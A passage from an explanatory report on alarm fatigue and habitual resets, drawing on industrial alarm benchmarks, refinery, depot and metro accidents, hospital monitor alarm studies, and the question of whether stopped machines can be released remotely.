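| Habit | "It always does that." | The Therac-25 operator in Tyler pressed P at once | Fewer false stops, and signals that distinguish an unusual stop from a routine one |
| Deliberate shortcut | "I don't know, but we were behind." | Workers bypass a guard to clear faults faster | Time to inspect, a safe way to troubleshoot, and managers who accept the delay |
| Wrong diagnosis | A confident explanation that is false | Engineers on the Smiler thought the stop was left over from an earlier fault | Independent information, such as a camera view or a call to someone who can see more |

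A remedy that doesn't fit the cause of the habit can waste effort or make matters worse. A warning poster does not give a rushed worker more time. An extra confirmation button may interrupt the habit for a week or two, but operators can learn to press two buttons as automatically as one. Discipline might deter someone who takes shortcuts for convenience, but it gives an operator who has misdiagnosed a fault a reason to hide her mistake, so nobody learns what misled her.

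A deliberate shortcut can also become a habit. In the cases from 2006 where workers had bypassed a guard for a particular task, 69% did not restore it for automatic operation, although most could have done so quickly. A worker may have a good reason to open the guard during set-up and may think about the risk the first time, but after months without an accident, she may no longer notice that the guard is off.

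## What has industry learned about operators and too many alarms?

Operators of refineries, power stations and ships face more false warnings than the worker in the aisle, because one control room can produce thousands of alarms a day. Engineers have counted these alarms since the 1990s, and some plants have removed most of them. There is much less evidence about whether operators then respond better to the alarms that remain.

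### How alarms turn into noise

A control room alarm sounds when a measurement crosses a threshold. Suppose a tank fills by 1% of its capacity a minute and an operator needs ten minutes to shut the inlet valve. An alarm at 85% sounds 15 minutes before the tank overflows, which leaves enough time to respond. But if the tank often reaches 87% in normal use, the threshold is too low, and the operator will hear many alarms when nothing is wrong.

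If a level hovers around the point that triggers an alarm, the alarm switches on and off repeatedly. Engineers can prevent this with a deadband, a margin the level must fall through before the alarm clears. With a 2% deadband, an alarm that starts at 85% clears only below 83%. Stanton's *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff* cites a 1984 finding that operators tend to acknowledge oscillating alarms before working out where they come from. *Alarm Management in the Maritime Industry* (Schliemann-Haug, Hemmingsen and Kloch, 2025) quotes a ship's engineer whose colleagues took turns sitting and muting spa pool alarms.

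Muting alarms can also hide later problems. On one cruise ship in that study, the crew silenced many alarms without acknowledging them. The system then made no sound when the same measurement crossed its threshold again.

Other alarms stay active for days because a machine is out of service or nobody has repaired a fault. HPOG's *Alarm handling* describes a petrochemical plant with 30 standing alarms, where nine alarms produced 85% of all alarm activity. An operator there could easily overlook a new alarm among the 30 already on the list.

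The worst overload comes during a process upset, when one failure sets off many alarms. A failed pump can cause low flow, low pressure and high temperature in several places, each with its own alarm. The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) gives more than ten alarms in ten minutes as an example of an alarm flood, which ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes.

Alarm systems often grow because adding an alarm seems a sensible response to each newly discovered hazard. *Avoiding the high risk of alarm floods*, from EEMUA, a British association of industrial equipment users, warns that the volume of alarms can itself cause failures.

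### The survey for Britain's safety regulator

In the late 1990s, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, commissioned a survey of alarm systems in the chemical and power industries. Bransby and Jenkinson presented early results at a London conference in *Alarm management in the chemical and power industries* (1997). *Synopsis* (Campbell Brown, 1997), a BP engineer's summary of the conference, reports that the visits so far had included four refineries, five chemical plants, three power stations, a pharmaceutical plant and a gas terminal.

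Some sites averaged more than one alarm every two minutes. Many alarms repeated or came from equipment that was out of service, and operators sometimes accepted alarms "blindly". The survey put the cost of incidents that better alarm systems might have prevented at up to £1 million per site per year.

The final report, in 1998, drew on 96 operators at 15 sites. Schliemann-Haug and colleagues report that, according to the operators, only 26% of the ten alarms they met most often required them to act. An operator who accepted one of these alarms without reading it would therefore usually have missed nothing that required action.

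### How many alarms can an operator handle?

EEMUA published its guide to alarm systems, EEMUA 191, in 1999, and Emerson's *Alarm management by numbers* (2016) credits the guide with the first widely circulated alarm benchmarks for the process industries. The guide recommends an average of less than one alarm per ten minutes in steady operation, and no more than ten in the first ten minutes after a major upset. The HSE survey had found an average of about five per ten minutes, so meeting the steady-operation benchmark meant cutting alarms by at least 80%.

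Many engineers doubted the limit for upsets. Reising and Montgomery (2005), in *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance*, describe a test of it from the previous year. Researchers timed what operators did in videos of upsets in a realistic simulator, and estimated that responding to one alarm took about 49 seconds on average. Earlier workload research had suggested keeping people busy for no more than 80% of the available time. On that basis, each alarm needs about 61 seconds, which allows just under ten alarms in ten minutes.

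The result matches EEMUA's limit, but it is based on response times, not on how often the responses were correct. ABB's *Tens, hundreds or thousands?* gives a weaker explanation of the benchmarks, stating that the mind can handle seven alarms, give or take two, in any ten minutes. That number closely resembles a famous 1956 estimate of how many items people can hold in short-term memory, which did not involve a ten-minute period.

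The table shows EEMUA's ratings for steady operation and the share of one operator's time that each alarm rate would take at 49 seconds per alarm. Reising and Montgomery's team added the rating for two to five alarms because the guide had none.

| Average alarms per 10 minutes | Rating | Share of operator's time |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 | Very likely to be acceptable | Less than 8% |
| 1 to 2 | Manageable | 8–16% |
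| 2 to 5 | Possibly over-demanding | 16–41% |
| 5 to 10 | Likely to be over-demanding | 41–82% |
| More than 10 | Very likely to be unacceptable | More than 82% |

According to ABB, the American standard ISA-18.2 sets a maximum of two alarms per ten minutes. The 2014 edition of the international standard IEC 62682 recommends no more than ten alarms in any ten-minute period. It also recommends that the ten most frequent alarms make up no more than 5% of the total.

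All three documents have changed since their first editions. The fourth edition of EEMUA 191, published in November 2024, adds material on remote sites, according to Plant & Works Engineering's *Good practice for all aspects of industrial alarm systems* (2024). The second edition of IEC 62682 appeared in December 2022. One catalogue still lists the 2016 edition of ISA-18.2, ISA's *Management of Alarm Systems for the Process Industries* (2016), as current, while another mentions a newer edition without giving its date.

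#### Refineries and ships against the benchmarks

Reising and Montgomery collected alarm data from 37 operator consoles in refineries and petrochemical plants, mostly in North America. The consoles averaged 2.3 alarms per ten minutes. About a third met EEMUA's target for steady operation, even though the data included upsets and shutdowns. But companies mainly supplied data from their better consoles, so the industry was probably doing worse overall.

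All 37 consoles had at least one ten-minute period with ten or more alarms, and 24 had at least one with more than 100. The two best consoles never exceeded 20 in ten minutes, but they may not have had a serious upset during the study.

Schliemann-Haug and colleagues found similar problems at sea. They surveyed 65 officers on 15 ships and analysed the engine room logs of 11, choosing ships with good safety records. All 11 ships had more than ten alarms in ten minutes at some point. In their worst ten minutes, a product tanker had 21 alarms and a cruise ship had almost 3,000. Dealing with the cruise ship's alarms at 49 seconds each would have taken one person about 40 hours.

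Of the engine room officers, 53% said that during a large fault they always or mostly had to accept alarms without time to read and understand them, as did 39% of the bridge officers. The officers judged that 29% of their ten most typical alarms needed action, close to the 26% in the HSE survey more than 25 years earlier.

The researchers also watched a night passage through the Strait of Gibraltar, when 163 alarms sounded on the bridge in 2 hours and 41 minutes. The officers later estimated 50 to 70. They had navigated mainly by looking out of the windows, which was probably safer than giving each alarm their full attention. But officers who don't remember half the alarms are unlikely to notice a new one.

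A follow-up report, Lloyd's Register's *Effective alarm management in the maritime industry* (2026), concludes from the same logs that crews routinely get more alarms than they can handle and that the alarms disturb their rest. The logs contain more than 40 million events from about 2,000 days of operation. That figure includes alarm-related events of all kinds, not just separate alarms.

### Three accidents

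#### Milford Haven, 1994

On 24 July 1994, an electrical storm disturbed several units at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales. HSE's investigation found that a valve at the outlet of a process vessel had stuck shut while the control system showed it as open. Staff kept pumping liquid hydrocarbons into the vessel. The liquid escaped through the pressure relief system into pipework that led to the flare and was not designed to carry so much liquid. A pipe broke and released about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons, which exploded.

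The upset lasted about five hours, and HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* describes a barrage of alarms throughout. In the last 11 minutes, two operators faced 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. If they had split the alarms evenly and spent 49 seconds on each, they would have needed almost two hours.

Fewer alarms would have given the operators time to think, but they also needed better information. Their screens had no overview where they could compare the flow into the vessel with the flow out. HSE recommended that the ultimate safety of a plant should not depend on an operator's response to a control system alarm.

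#### Buncefield, 2005

The gauge on one petrol tank at the Buncefield fuel depot, north of London, stuck 14 times between the end of August 2005 and the explosion on 11 December, according to the official investigation. Supervisors sometimes freed the gauge by raising it to its highest position and letting it settle again. At other times they called a contractor. Nobody identified the cause, and staff did not always log the fault.

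On the night of the accident, the gauge stuck again while petrol was flowing into the tank. The ordinary high-level alarms relied on the same gauge, so they did not sound. A separate switch should have shut off the flow, but it did not work because staff had not fitted the padlock needed to hold its test lever in the right position. More than 250,000 litres of petrol overflowed. The explosion that followed injured 43 people and killed no one.

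Cutting the number of alarms would not have helped, because the operators received none for the overfilling tank. The supervisors' mistake resembled the repeated resets on the AirAsia aircraft. Each time they freed the gauge, it worked for a while, so the recurring fault looked like a series of small inconveniences.

#### The Washington Metro, 2009

Washington's Metro detects trains by sending an electrical signal through a section of track. A train's wheels short-circuit the signal, and the control system registers the section as occupied. On 22 June 2009, a faulty circuit near Fort Totten station failed to detect a stationary train. The system let the next train continue at speed, and the collision killed nine people.

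The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the circuit had been failing to detect trains since crews replaced one of its components five days earlier. Most trains had enough speed to roll through the section, but a slower one stopped with its whole length inside it. The control centre's software produced alarms when circuits failed to detect trains, but these alarms were so common across the network that they no longer meant anything to the staff.

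A single alarm of this kind was usually harmless, but repeated alarms from one circuit that had just been serviced deserved a closer look. Few people could spot that pattern in a long list, so the controllers would have needed a display that grouped the alarms by circuit.

### Alarm rationalisation

Alarm rationalisation is a review in which a plant justifies every alarm or removes it. AIChE, the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, explains its purpose in human terms: the operator must believe that every alarm is valid and requires a response. A typical review works as follows:

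1. The company writes an alarm philosophy, a document that defines what counts as an alarm and how to set priorities.
2. Engineers use the logs to find the alarms that sound most often.
3. A team that includes operators asks what each alarm warns of, what the operator should do, and what happens if nobody responds. If there is nothing to do, the signal becomes an entry in a log.
4. The team sets the threshold so that the operator has time to act, and adds a deadband or short delay to prevent repeats.
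5. It gives each alarm a priority according to the harm it could prevent and the time available.
6. The plant records the reasons, trains its operators and keeps checking the logs.

For the tank in the earlier example, an alarm set at 89% would not sound during normal filling and would still leave 11 minutes for a ten-minute job. If a one-minute margin were too small, the team would have to change the process, for example by filling the tank more slowly.

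The review can also combine alarms that share a cause. Campbell Brown reports that engineers at the Sizewell B nuclear power station found they could replace 696 alarms from four duplicate sets of protection equipment with 233. Software can switch off alarms that are irrelevant in the plant's current state. One supplier reported that its software cut the number of alarms set off by a heater's shutdown from 176 to 14.

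The largest documented reduction in Reising and Montgomery's study was at a plant they call Site D. Rationalisation cut its average alarm rate by 33%, although the number of configured alarms rose by nearly 20%. Monthly reviews of the most frequent alarms then cut the rate by another 33% of its original level in the first year and about 20% in the second. After a further 8% cut in the third year, the rate was about 6% of its original level. Another plant, Site C, had been rationalising for ten years and still had high alarm rates. It cut them by about 75% in six months once it began to monitor its alarms routinely and fix the most frequent ones.

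Schliemann-Haug and colleagues describe a seven-day trial on a cruise ship, where one of them worked with the crew on the ten most frequent alarms. They fixed the causes of six, which had gone off 101,925 times in the previous six months, or about 21% of all alarms. The owner later dealt with the other four. The study does not give a measured alarm rate for the months after the repairs.

Two of the ten alarms came from tanks in the ship's steam plant. The crew had heard them thousands of times, but they were not false. Someone had mounted two valves incorrectly, so the controllers were working in reverse. If engineers had only changed the alarm thresholds, there would have been fewer alarms, but the fault would have stayed hidden.

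### Better responses or better counts?

The four plants in Reising and Montgomery's study reported alarm rates, not how quickly operators responded or how many mistakes they made. The ship trial also measured success by the number of alarms removed. So it is well established that industry can reduce alarms, but mostly inferred that this helps operators perform better.

Reducing the number of alarms should help operators respond better. Responding properly takes 41% of an operator's time at five alarms per ten minutes and 8% at one. A larger share of the remaining alarms should also be genuine, and in laboratory experiments people respond faster to warnings that are more often genuine.

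But a plant can lower its alarm count without helping its operators. National Power, which ran the Drax power station in England, programmed its alarm system to hide any alarm that sounded more than ten times in five minutes. The system hid it for 20 minutes at first and doubled the period each time the problem returned, up to 640 minutes. This kept repeated alarms from obscuring others, and a change of colour marked the hidden ones. But an operator could go more than ten hours without hearing an alarm whose cause was getting worse.

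Average alarm rates can also improve while alarm floods remain as bad as before. After its 75% reduction, Site C still had high alarm rates following major upsets, when operators most need help. Operators may also resist reductions, as they did at Sizewell B, where they were used to frequent alarms.

The Energy Institute's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms* separates the question of whether the number of alarms is acceptable from the question of whether the high-priority ones give the operator the best chance of responding successfully. A plant could test the second by simulating the same upset with its old and new alarm settings and comparing how many operators find the cause in time.

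### Applying the lessons to resets

A company with many false stops can start as the refineries and ships did, by finding the few sources that cause the most stops. On the ships, the ten most frequent alarms made up about 39% of all alarms on average. If a few badly placed racks and dirty scanners caused a similar share of the warehouse's 1,000 monthly stops, fixing them would leave 610. With 40 hours a month for inspections, workers could then check 79% of the stops instead of 48%.

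The valves on the cruise ship show that frequent stops are not necessarily false. A truck that stops at the same corner every day may have a fault that nobody has looked for. Buncefield applies even more directly, because freeing the gauge, like pressing reset, put equipment back into service without showing why it had failed.

Other control-room methods would be dangerous on a machine. A plant can delete an alarm that needs no response, but deleting a safety stop would also remove the braking. If a truck's controller used the system at Drax, it would ignore the scanner after ten stops in five minutes, possibly while a crowd was crossing the aisle.

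The alarm benchmarks don't apply to resets. They depend on how quickly an operator must respond before a process gets out of control, whereas a truck on a latched stop can usually wait. Resets also take longer. One alarm every ten minutes is acceptable when each takes 49 seconds to handle, but one reset every ten minutes, each with a five-minute inspection, would take up half a worker's shift.

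## What do hospital studies show about repeated alarms?

Hospital researchers have filmed nurses at work and timed how quickly they respond to alarms, which few industrial studies have done. The bedside monitors in these studies track heart rhythm, breathing, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sound an alarm when a reading crosses a set limit or a sensor comes loose. Most of these alarms need no action. It is less clear whether hearing so many makes nurses slower to respond to the few that need action.

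### How many alarms sound, and how many matter?

For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every monitor alarm for 461 adults in five intensive care units in San Francisco. The monitors produced more than 2.5 million alarms in 31 days. Most were only messages on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, an average of 187 per bed per day.

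Four nurse scientists checked 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms by hand and judged 88.8% of them false. When an alarm signaled a stopped heart, for example, they looked for a heartbeat on any of seven electrical traces, or for a pulse in the blood pressure or oxygen signal. Even true alarms often called for no treatment. Of 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heart rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to treat. The most serious alarms latched, meaning they kept sounding until someone silenced them, even when they had been set off by a patient brushing their teeth.

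Alarm counts have remained high since then. Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, counted 396,011 alarms in two months at three Swedish hospitals. At the two busier departments, an alarm sounded every 30 seconds on average. About 86% of the alarms were technical, meaning the monitor could not get a reading, often because of a loose sensor. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* (2026) found that 87% of 565,413 alarms in a Kenyan newborn unit lasted 30 seconds or less.

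Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework*, cite a figure of about 820 alarms per intensive care patient per day. The San Francisco figure of 187 is much lower, but the two counts may not cover the same things. Including silent screen messages raises the San Francisco total to about 1,250 per bed per day.

The share of actionable alarms also varies. *Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions*, by Paine, Goel and colleagues, covers research published up to April 2015. It reports shares from less than 1% to 26% in adult intensive care, 20% to 36% on adult wards, and 1% on a children's ward.

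An alarm can be accurate and still need no action. Bonafide, Lin and colleagues therefore used the terms "valid" and "actionable" instead of "true" and "false" in *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time* (2015). An alarm was valid if it described the patient's condition correctly, and actionable if it also led to treatment or a consultation, or should have. In the children's intensive care unit they studied, 95.4% of heart rate alarms were valid but only 1% were actionable. A better sensor would have removed few of those alarms, because the children's heart rates really were outside the set limits.

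### Do nurses respond more slowly after many alarms?

Bonafide's team filmed 36 nurses at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia for 210 hours. They timed how long a nurse took to enter the child's room, or look in through a door or window, after a potentially critical alarm sounded with no clinician in the room. For each alarm, they also counted how many alarms needing no action had sounded for the same child in the previous two hours. The table groups the alarms by this count and shows how many minutes passed before nurses had responded to half and three quarters of the alarms in each group.

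| Earlier alarms needing no action | Intensive care: half | Intensive care: three quarters | Ward: half | Ward: three quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 | 8.0 | 9.8 | 17.8 |
| 30–79 | 6.3 | 17.8 | 11.6 | 22.4 |
| 80 or more | 16.0 | 28.4 | 8.3 | 57.6 |

In intensive care, the median response time was ten times as long in the highest group as in the lowest. On the ward, the median hardly changed, but the slowest responses became much slower. The highest group included only 27 alarms in intensive care and 58 on the ward.

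Alarm fatigue could explain this pattern, but so could other factors. The sample was too small to adjust for how busy each nurse was or how ill each child was. Because the researchers counted alarms separately for each child, a nurse who responded slowly after 80 alarms may have learned, for example, that the child kicks her oxygen sensor loose.

Paine and colleagues found only one other study of this question. On an adult orthopaedic ward, nurses took 57.6 seconds to respond to patients with the most alarms and 45.4 seconds to those with the fewest. That study found no link between response time and exposure to false alarms in particular.

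#### The larger video study

Bonafide's team then filmed 551 hours of care by 38 nurses for 100 children on a medical unit. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) reports that the monitors produced 11,745 alarms, of which 50, or about one in 235, were actionable. The median response time, adjusted for other factors, was 10.4 minutes.

This time the researchers could examine many influences together, and the number of recent alarms needing no action made no difference to response time. Other factors did:

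- Nurses took 1.2 minutes to respond to alarms for a lethal heart rhythm, compared with 10.4 for other alarms.
- They took 3.5 minutes if they had only one patient, and 10.6 if they had more than two.
- They took 5.5 minutes if the child had already had an alarm that needed intervention, and 10.7 otherwise.
- They took 6.3 minutes if no family member was in the room, and 11.7 if one was.

Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?* reports that nurses responded to actionable alarms in less than a minute on average. The 10.4-minute figure therefore mostly reflects how long nurses left alarms that could wait.

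These results weaken the case that two hours of frequent alarms slow a nurse's response, but longer exposure might still do so. Responses became a little slower with each hour of the shift. Nurses with at least a year's experience took 8.8 minutes to respond, compared with 4.4 for newer nurses. HealthDay's *Chronic Alarm Fatigue Key Determinant of Response Time* (2017) attributes slower responses to "chronic alarm fatigue", but experienced nurses may be better at recognising which alarms can wait. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to compare how quickly each group responds to actionable alarms, and 50 such alarms are probably too few.

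A Dutch study also found that nurses choose which alarms to answer. For *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms* (2017), Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues filmed the rooms of ten premature babies for almost 2,400 hours. When no nurse was in the room, one arrived within 90 seconds for only 26% of critical alarms. But half of the low-oxygen alarms lasted ten seconds or less, so many had ended before a nurse could have reached the room. Nurses were more likely to come if an alarm continued, and they responded faster to babies in unstable condition.

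### What does an 11-second response mean?

Staff in the Swedish emergency departments seem far quicker. They confirmed high-severity alarms, such as those for a stopped heart or very low oxygen, in a median of 11 seconds. For low-severity alarms, such as those for a moderately fast heartbeat, the median was 132 seconds.

Johansson and colleagues also tested whether confirmation slowed as alarms became more frequent. Median confirmation time rose by one second for every 128 extra alarms an hour for high-severity alarms, and for every 4.8 extra alarms an hour for low-severity ones. The departments had about 100 technical alarms an hour at 5 a.m. and 350 in the afternoon. If the relationship holds across that range, the 250 extra alarms an hour would add about 2 seconds to the high-severity median and 52 seconds to the low-severity one. On this measure, staff prioritized high-severity alarms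 as alarms became more frequent.

However, confirming an alarm, called acknowledging elsewhere, means pressing a button on the monitor. The recorded time does not show whether the person looked at the patient, understood the problem or treated it. An alarm confirmed after 11 seconds might involve a nurse who rushed to the bed and found the patient struggling to breathe, or one who was already standing there and silenced it without looking up.

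The figures from Sweden and Philadelphia can't be used to compare how attentive the nurses were, because the studies covered different alarms. The Philadelphia researchers timed how long a nurse took to arrive and left out alarms that sounded while a clinician was in the room. The Swedish records included alarms with staff at the bedside, often in open areas where everyone could hear them. Staff had to confirm a high-severity alarm by hand at the bedside. A low-severity alarm stopped by itself if the reading returned to normal, so staff had less reason to hurry.

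Medians can also hide the most dangerous delays. In the Swedish study, a quarter of the high-severity alarms took more than 33 seconds to confirm, and a quarter of the low-severity ones took almost 15 minutes or more. On the ward in the first Philadelphia study, exposure to alarms seemed to affect mainly the slowest responses. The Swedish study analyzed medians, so it could have missed such an effect. Johansson and colleagues also could not tell which alarms were true.

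Automatic records have a similar gap when an alarm stops without anyone pressing a button. *Reducing Alarm Burden in a Level IV Neonatal Intensive Care Unit* describes a unit where 67% of the less urgent oxygen alarms ended this way. The log did not show whether the baby had recovered without help or a nurse had turned up the oxygen, so an alarm that seems to have been ignored may have been handled correctly.

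### Can ignoring an alarm be a skill?

Nurses cannot investigate every alarm, so the useful question is whether they choose the right ones. The children in the larger Philadelphia study had about 21 alarms an hour each. If a nurse with three such patients spent one minute on every alarm, she would need more than 60 minutes in each hour, with no time left to give medicine or talk to a parent.

Bonafide and colleagues think nurses use rules of thumb to judge how likely an alarm is to signal something life-threatening. For example, a nurse may know that one child has been stable all day, that another needed help an hour ago, or that a parent is at the bedside and might call out if something were wrong. The nurses responded to actionable alarms in under a minute, which suggests that these judgements were mostly good. The hospital also described its nurses as highly skilled at predicting which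 alarms would matter.

The way researchers classify alarms could make nurses look more skilled than they are. Suppose a child's oxygen level dips for two minutes. If a nurse arrives after 30 seconds and adjusts the oxygen supply, the alarm counts as actionable. If she arrives after ten minutes, the dip is over, and a reviewer may conclude that nobody needed to do anything. Prompt responses would then cause alarms to be classified as actionable, in addition to actionable alarms causing prompt responses. The 2015 definition reduces this problem by including alarms that should have led to action, but reviewers still have to recognise those cases on video.

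#### What nurses say

Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2025) interviewed 27 intensive care nurses in southwest China for *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue*. The nurses described both skill and fatigue. Experienced nurses said they could tell from an alarm's tone and colour which machine it came from and how urgent it was. Some replaced an infusion before it ran out, so the pump's alarm never sounded. New nurses sometimes failed to notice an alarm right beside them, or stopped whatever they were doing to answer every one.

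One nurse said that people become "immune" to the alarm sounds after a long time in the unit. Another had seen colleagues turn off blood pressure monitoring. A nurse who leaves one familiar alarm unanswered can still respond to the next, but with the monitoring off, the machine stays silent however far the pressure falls. What the nurse knew about the patient may be out of date an hour later.

A nurse manager interviewed by Liu and colleagues said that some staff ignore brief changes that resolve by themselves, whereas her "first reaction is to clear the alarm". Liu and colleagues treat this reaction as a sign of responsibility. It could equally be habit, since she said the sound made her uneasy but did not mention looking at the patient.

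Responsibility can also become unclear when many people hear the same alarm. The Swedish departments had nobody assigned to the central monitors, and almost everyone interviewed there thought the whole team was responsible. A physician with ten years' experience said that staff may leave an alarm because each thinks it is someone else's problem. This problem is different from fatigue or skilled selection, and having fewer alarms would not necessarily solve it.

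#### What counts as alarm fatigue?

Researchers disagree partly because they measure different things. *Alarm fatigue in healthcare* (Michels, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 32 publications and found no agreed definition of alarm fatigue and 27 ways of measuring it. Sixteen of the publications used questionnaires, six used observation or direct measurement, and two used laboratory tasks.

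Michels and colleagues propose a definition of alarm fatigue that combines sensory overload, emotional strain and reduced responsiveness, but these may not occur together. A nurse distressed by the noise might score high on a questionnaire yet respond to every serious alarm, while a calm colleague ignores them all. A questionnaire is good for studying nurses' distress, but it cannot establish that they miss alarms.

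Questionnaire results on exposure are also inconsistent. Some studies in the review found more alarm fatigue among experienced staff, and others found less. *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses*, a German survey of 70 nurses, found that those who worked more than eight days a month did not report significantly more fatigue than those who worked fewer. With so few nurses, the survey could have missed a modest difference.

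### Do missed alarms harm patients?

Missed alarms have contributed to deaths. Drew and colleagues describe a patient at a leading American hospital whose heart slowed and then stopped. The monitor had sounded several low-heart-rate alarms, but none of the staff on duty remembered hearing them. The case drew wide press coverage in 2010, and federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

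The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, received reports of 98 alarm-related incidents between 2009 and 2012, including 80 deaths. Reporting is voluntary, so the true number is probably higher, according to *Patient Monitoring Alarms in an Intensive Care Unit*. *A Narrative Review on In-Hospital Alarm Fatigue and Telemetry Monitoring Failure* cites another count, based on US Food and Drug Administration data, that attributes 566 deaths between 2005 and 2010 to alarm-related problems.

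These reports show that the danger is real, but not how much of it comes from repeated exposure to alarms. An "alarm-related" death may involve a dead battery, a wrongly connected lead or a message that never reached the nurse. The reports also leave out the times when staff ignored an alarm and the patient was fine, so nobody can use them to calculate the risk per ignored alarm. To measure the effect of exposure, researchers would have to compare outcomes for similar patients on noisy and quiet wards, and they would need a great many patients because serious events are rare.

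### Do the remedies improve care?

Reducing the number of alarms does not guarantee safer patients. In a randomised trial that Paine and colleagues reviewed, setting the alarm limit for blood oxygen at 85% instead of the usual 90% reduced alarms by 61%, but patients had significantly more episodes of genuinely low oxygen. The 90% limit had presumably prompted staff to act before some patients got worse.

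The same trial's data suggested that delaying each alarm by 15 seconds would have removed about as many. Most brief dips would have ended before the alarm sounded, but staff would have learned later about sudden, severe ones.

A more encouraging study in the review reported fewer emergency rescues and fewer transfers to intensive care. The hospital had combined wider alarm limits and alarm delays with continuous monitoring of every patient on the ward. The improvement may therefore have come from monitoring patients who had previously gone unmonitored rather than from reducing unnecessary alarms.

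#### The safety-huddle trial

*Safety huddles* are short daily meetings at which nurses and doctors discuss risks on their unit. In *Safety Huddle Intervention for Reducing Physiologic Monitor Alarms*, researchers at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia tested whether discussing alarms at these meetings could reduce them. They paired eight units and tossed a coin to decide which unit in each pair would discuss alarms. On weekdays, they gave those four units a sheet listing up to four children with the most serious alarms in the previous four hours, along with each child's alarm settings.

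Staff agreed on changes in 62% of the 580 discussions and nearly always carried them out. The most common change was to stop monitoring a child who no longer needed it. Staff also limited monitoring to times when a child was asleep or alone, widened heart rate limits and replaced sensors.

Children whose alarms staff discussed at a meeting had 135 fewer alarms over the next day. Children who were not discussed had 38 fewer, probably in part because the researchers had selected both groups at a time when their alarms were frequent. The difference of 97 alarms a day is the better estimate of the discussions' effect, although the children discussed were not chosen at random.

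Across whole units, the meetings made no detectable difference. Staff on each unit discussed an average of only 0.85 children a day. The researchers gave the example of a unit with 20 patients and 1,200 alarms a day. If staff changed the monitoring for 60% of the children they discussed, and each change removed 119 alarms a day, the unit would have 61 fewer alarms a day, a 5% reduction. New patients with many alarms could easily cancel out that reduction.

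The researchers looked for harm and found none. None of the children discussed needed an emergency resuscitation call, and none of 26 calls to a rapid response team resulted from the changes. The trial supports the claim that a team can safely reduce the alarms from a particular child's monitor. It does not show whether nurses then notice deterioration sooner, because it counted alarms and did not measure how quickly nurses responded to those that remained.

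#### Changing how nurses respond

*Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* came closer to measuring care by assessing how nurses responded to alarms. It counted a response as effective if the nurse checked the alarm, interpreted the signs, and dealt with the cause or told a doctor. A response was ineffective if the nurse delayed it, ignored the alarm, or silenced or deactivated the alarm without investigating the cause. The share of effective responses rose from 38.9% before nurses received the manual to 46.9% afterwards.

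The improvement was modest, and more than half of the responses were still ineffective by this standard. The standard may be too strict for a busy ward, because it counts every ignored alarm as a failure, even when the nurse correctly judged that it could wait.

Nurses also need the authority to act on what they learn. In Philadelphia, changing an alarm limit required a doctor's order. *Alarm fatigue mitigation through nurse empowerment* (Ron, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) reports that most Israeli hospitals have also left the limits to doctors, although each hospital is free to decide otherwise. A nurse who knows a limit is wrong for her patient may have to keep silencing the alarm until a doctor changes the limit. The Swedish nurses could adjust limits before a doctor saw the patient, but staff there said this rarely happened, so authority alone may not be enough.

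### From the bedside to the reset button

Treatment continues during a bedside alarm, so a nurse who ignores it can go on helping another patient while the drip runs. A safety stop halts the machine, and the people waiting for it want it running again. Hospital staff therefore typically fail by responding late or not at all, while operators at a reset button typically fail by responding too quickly, as the Therac-25 operator in Tyler did when a pause interrupted treatment.

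An empty infusion pump creates similar pressure. One nurse told Zhu and colleagues in an interview that when a pump runs out at night, staff may rush to prepare a new infusion and skip steps in the procedure. A prompt response to the alarm can therefore leave the patient less protected.

Response time is therefore a misleading way to judge resets. Although a nurse who reaches a child within a minute has probably done well, a worker who clears a stop within five seconds probably hasn't inspected anything. A company would learn more by recording whether the worker looked for the cause, as the researchers did in the study of the alarm manual.

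Skilled ignoring is also harder to justify at a machine. A nurse must leave some alarms because another patient may need her more, but a truck on a latched stop can usually wait. The nurse may also look after the same child all shift and see whether her judgement was right, whereas a worker seldom learns what happened to a truck after she released it.

Even so, some workers may be good at spotting the unusual stop, and a company could test this as the Philadelphia researchers did. Someone other than the worker would examine a sample of stops afterwards and decide which were genuine. If workers had inspected half of the genuine stops but only a tenth of the false ones, they would be choosing with some skill, though still missing half of the genuine stops. If they had inspected a tenth of both, their experience would not be helping them choose.

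## Does the person have to be at the machine?

The worker in the aisle spends most of each reset walking to the truck. A colleague at a desk could check the truck's cameras and release it within seconds. Companies with large fleets of warehouse robots and robotaxis already recover many stuck machines this way. These machines have often paused because their software could not decide what to do, rather than because a protective system detected a danger. In both cases, a remote worker decides whether it is safe to continue.

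### Reasons to send someone

ISO 13849-1 puts the reset button where the operator can see the danger zone, which for a truck in an aisle means near the truck. There she can bend down to look under the forks, step sideways to see past the pallet, and call out in case someone is behind the racks. A fixed camera gives her only one view, which hides anything behind the load. Koopman points out that a vehicle without good sensors underneath may not detect a person trapped under it.

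She can also notice things that no sensor on the truck measures, such as the smell of hot brakes or a puddle of oil. In the earlier formula, this raises d, the chance that looking reveals the problem.

Walking to the truck may make an operator more willing to look before releasing it. After a four-minute walk, a one-minute inspection makes the job only a quarter longer. For someone who can release the truck from a desk in three seconds, watching the video for a minute makes the job about twenty times as long. But a long walk also gives people a reason to look for a shortcut, just as machine guards that slowed work gave people a reason to look for ways around them.

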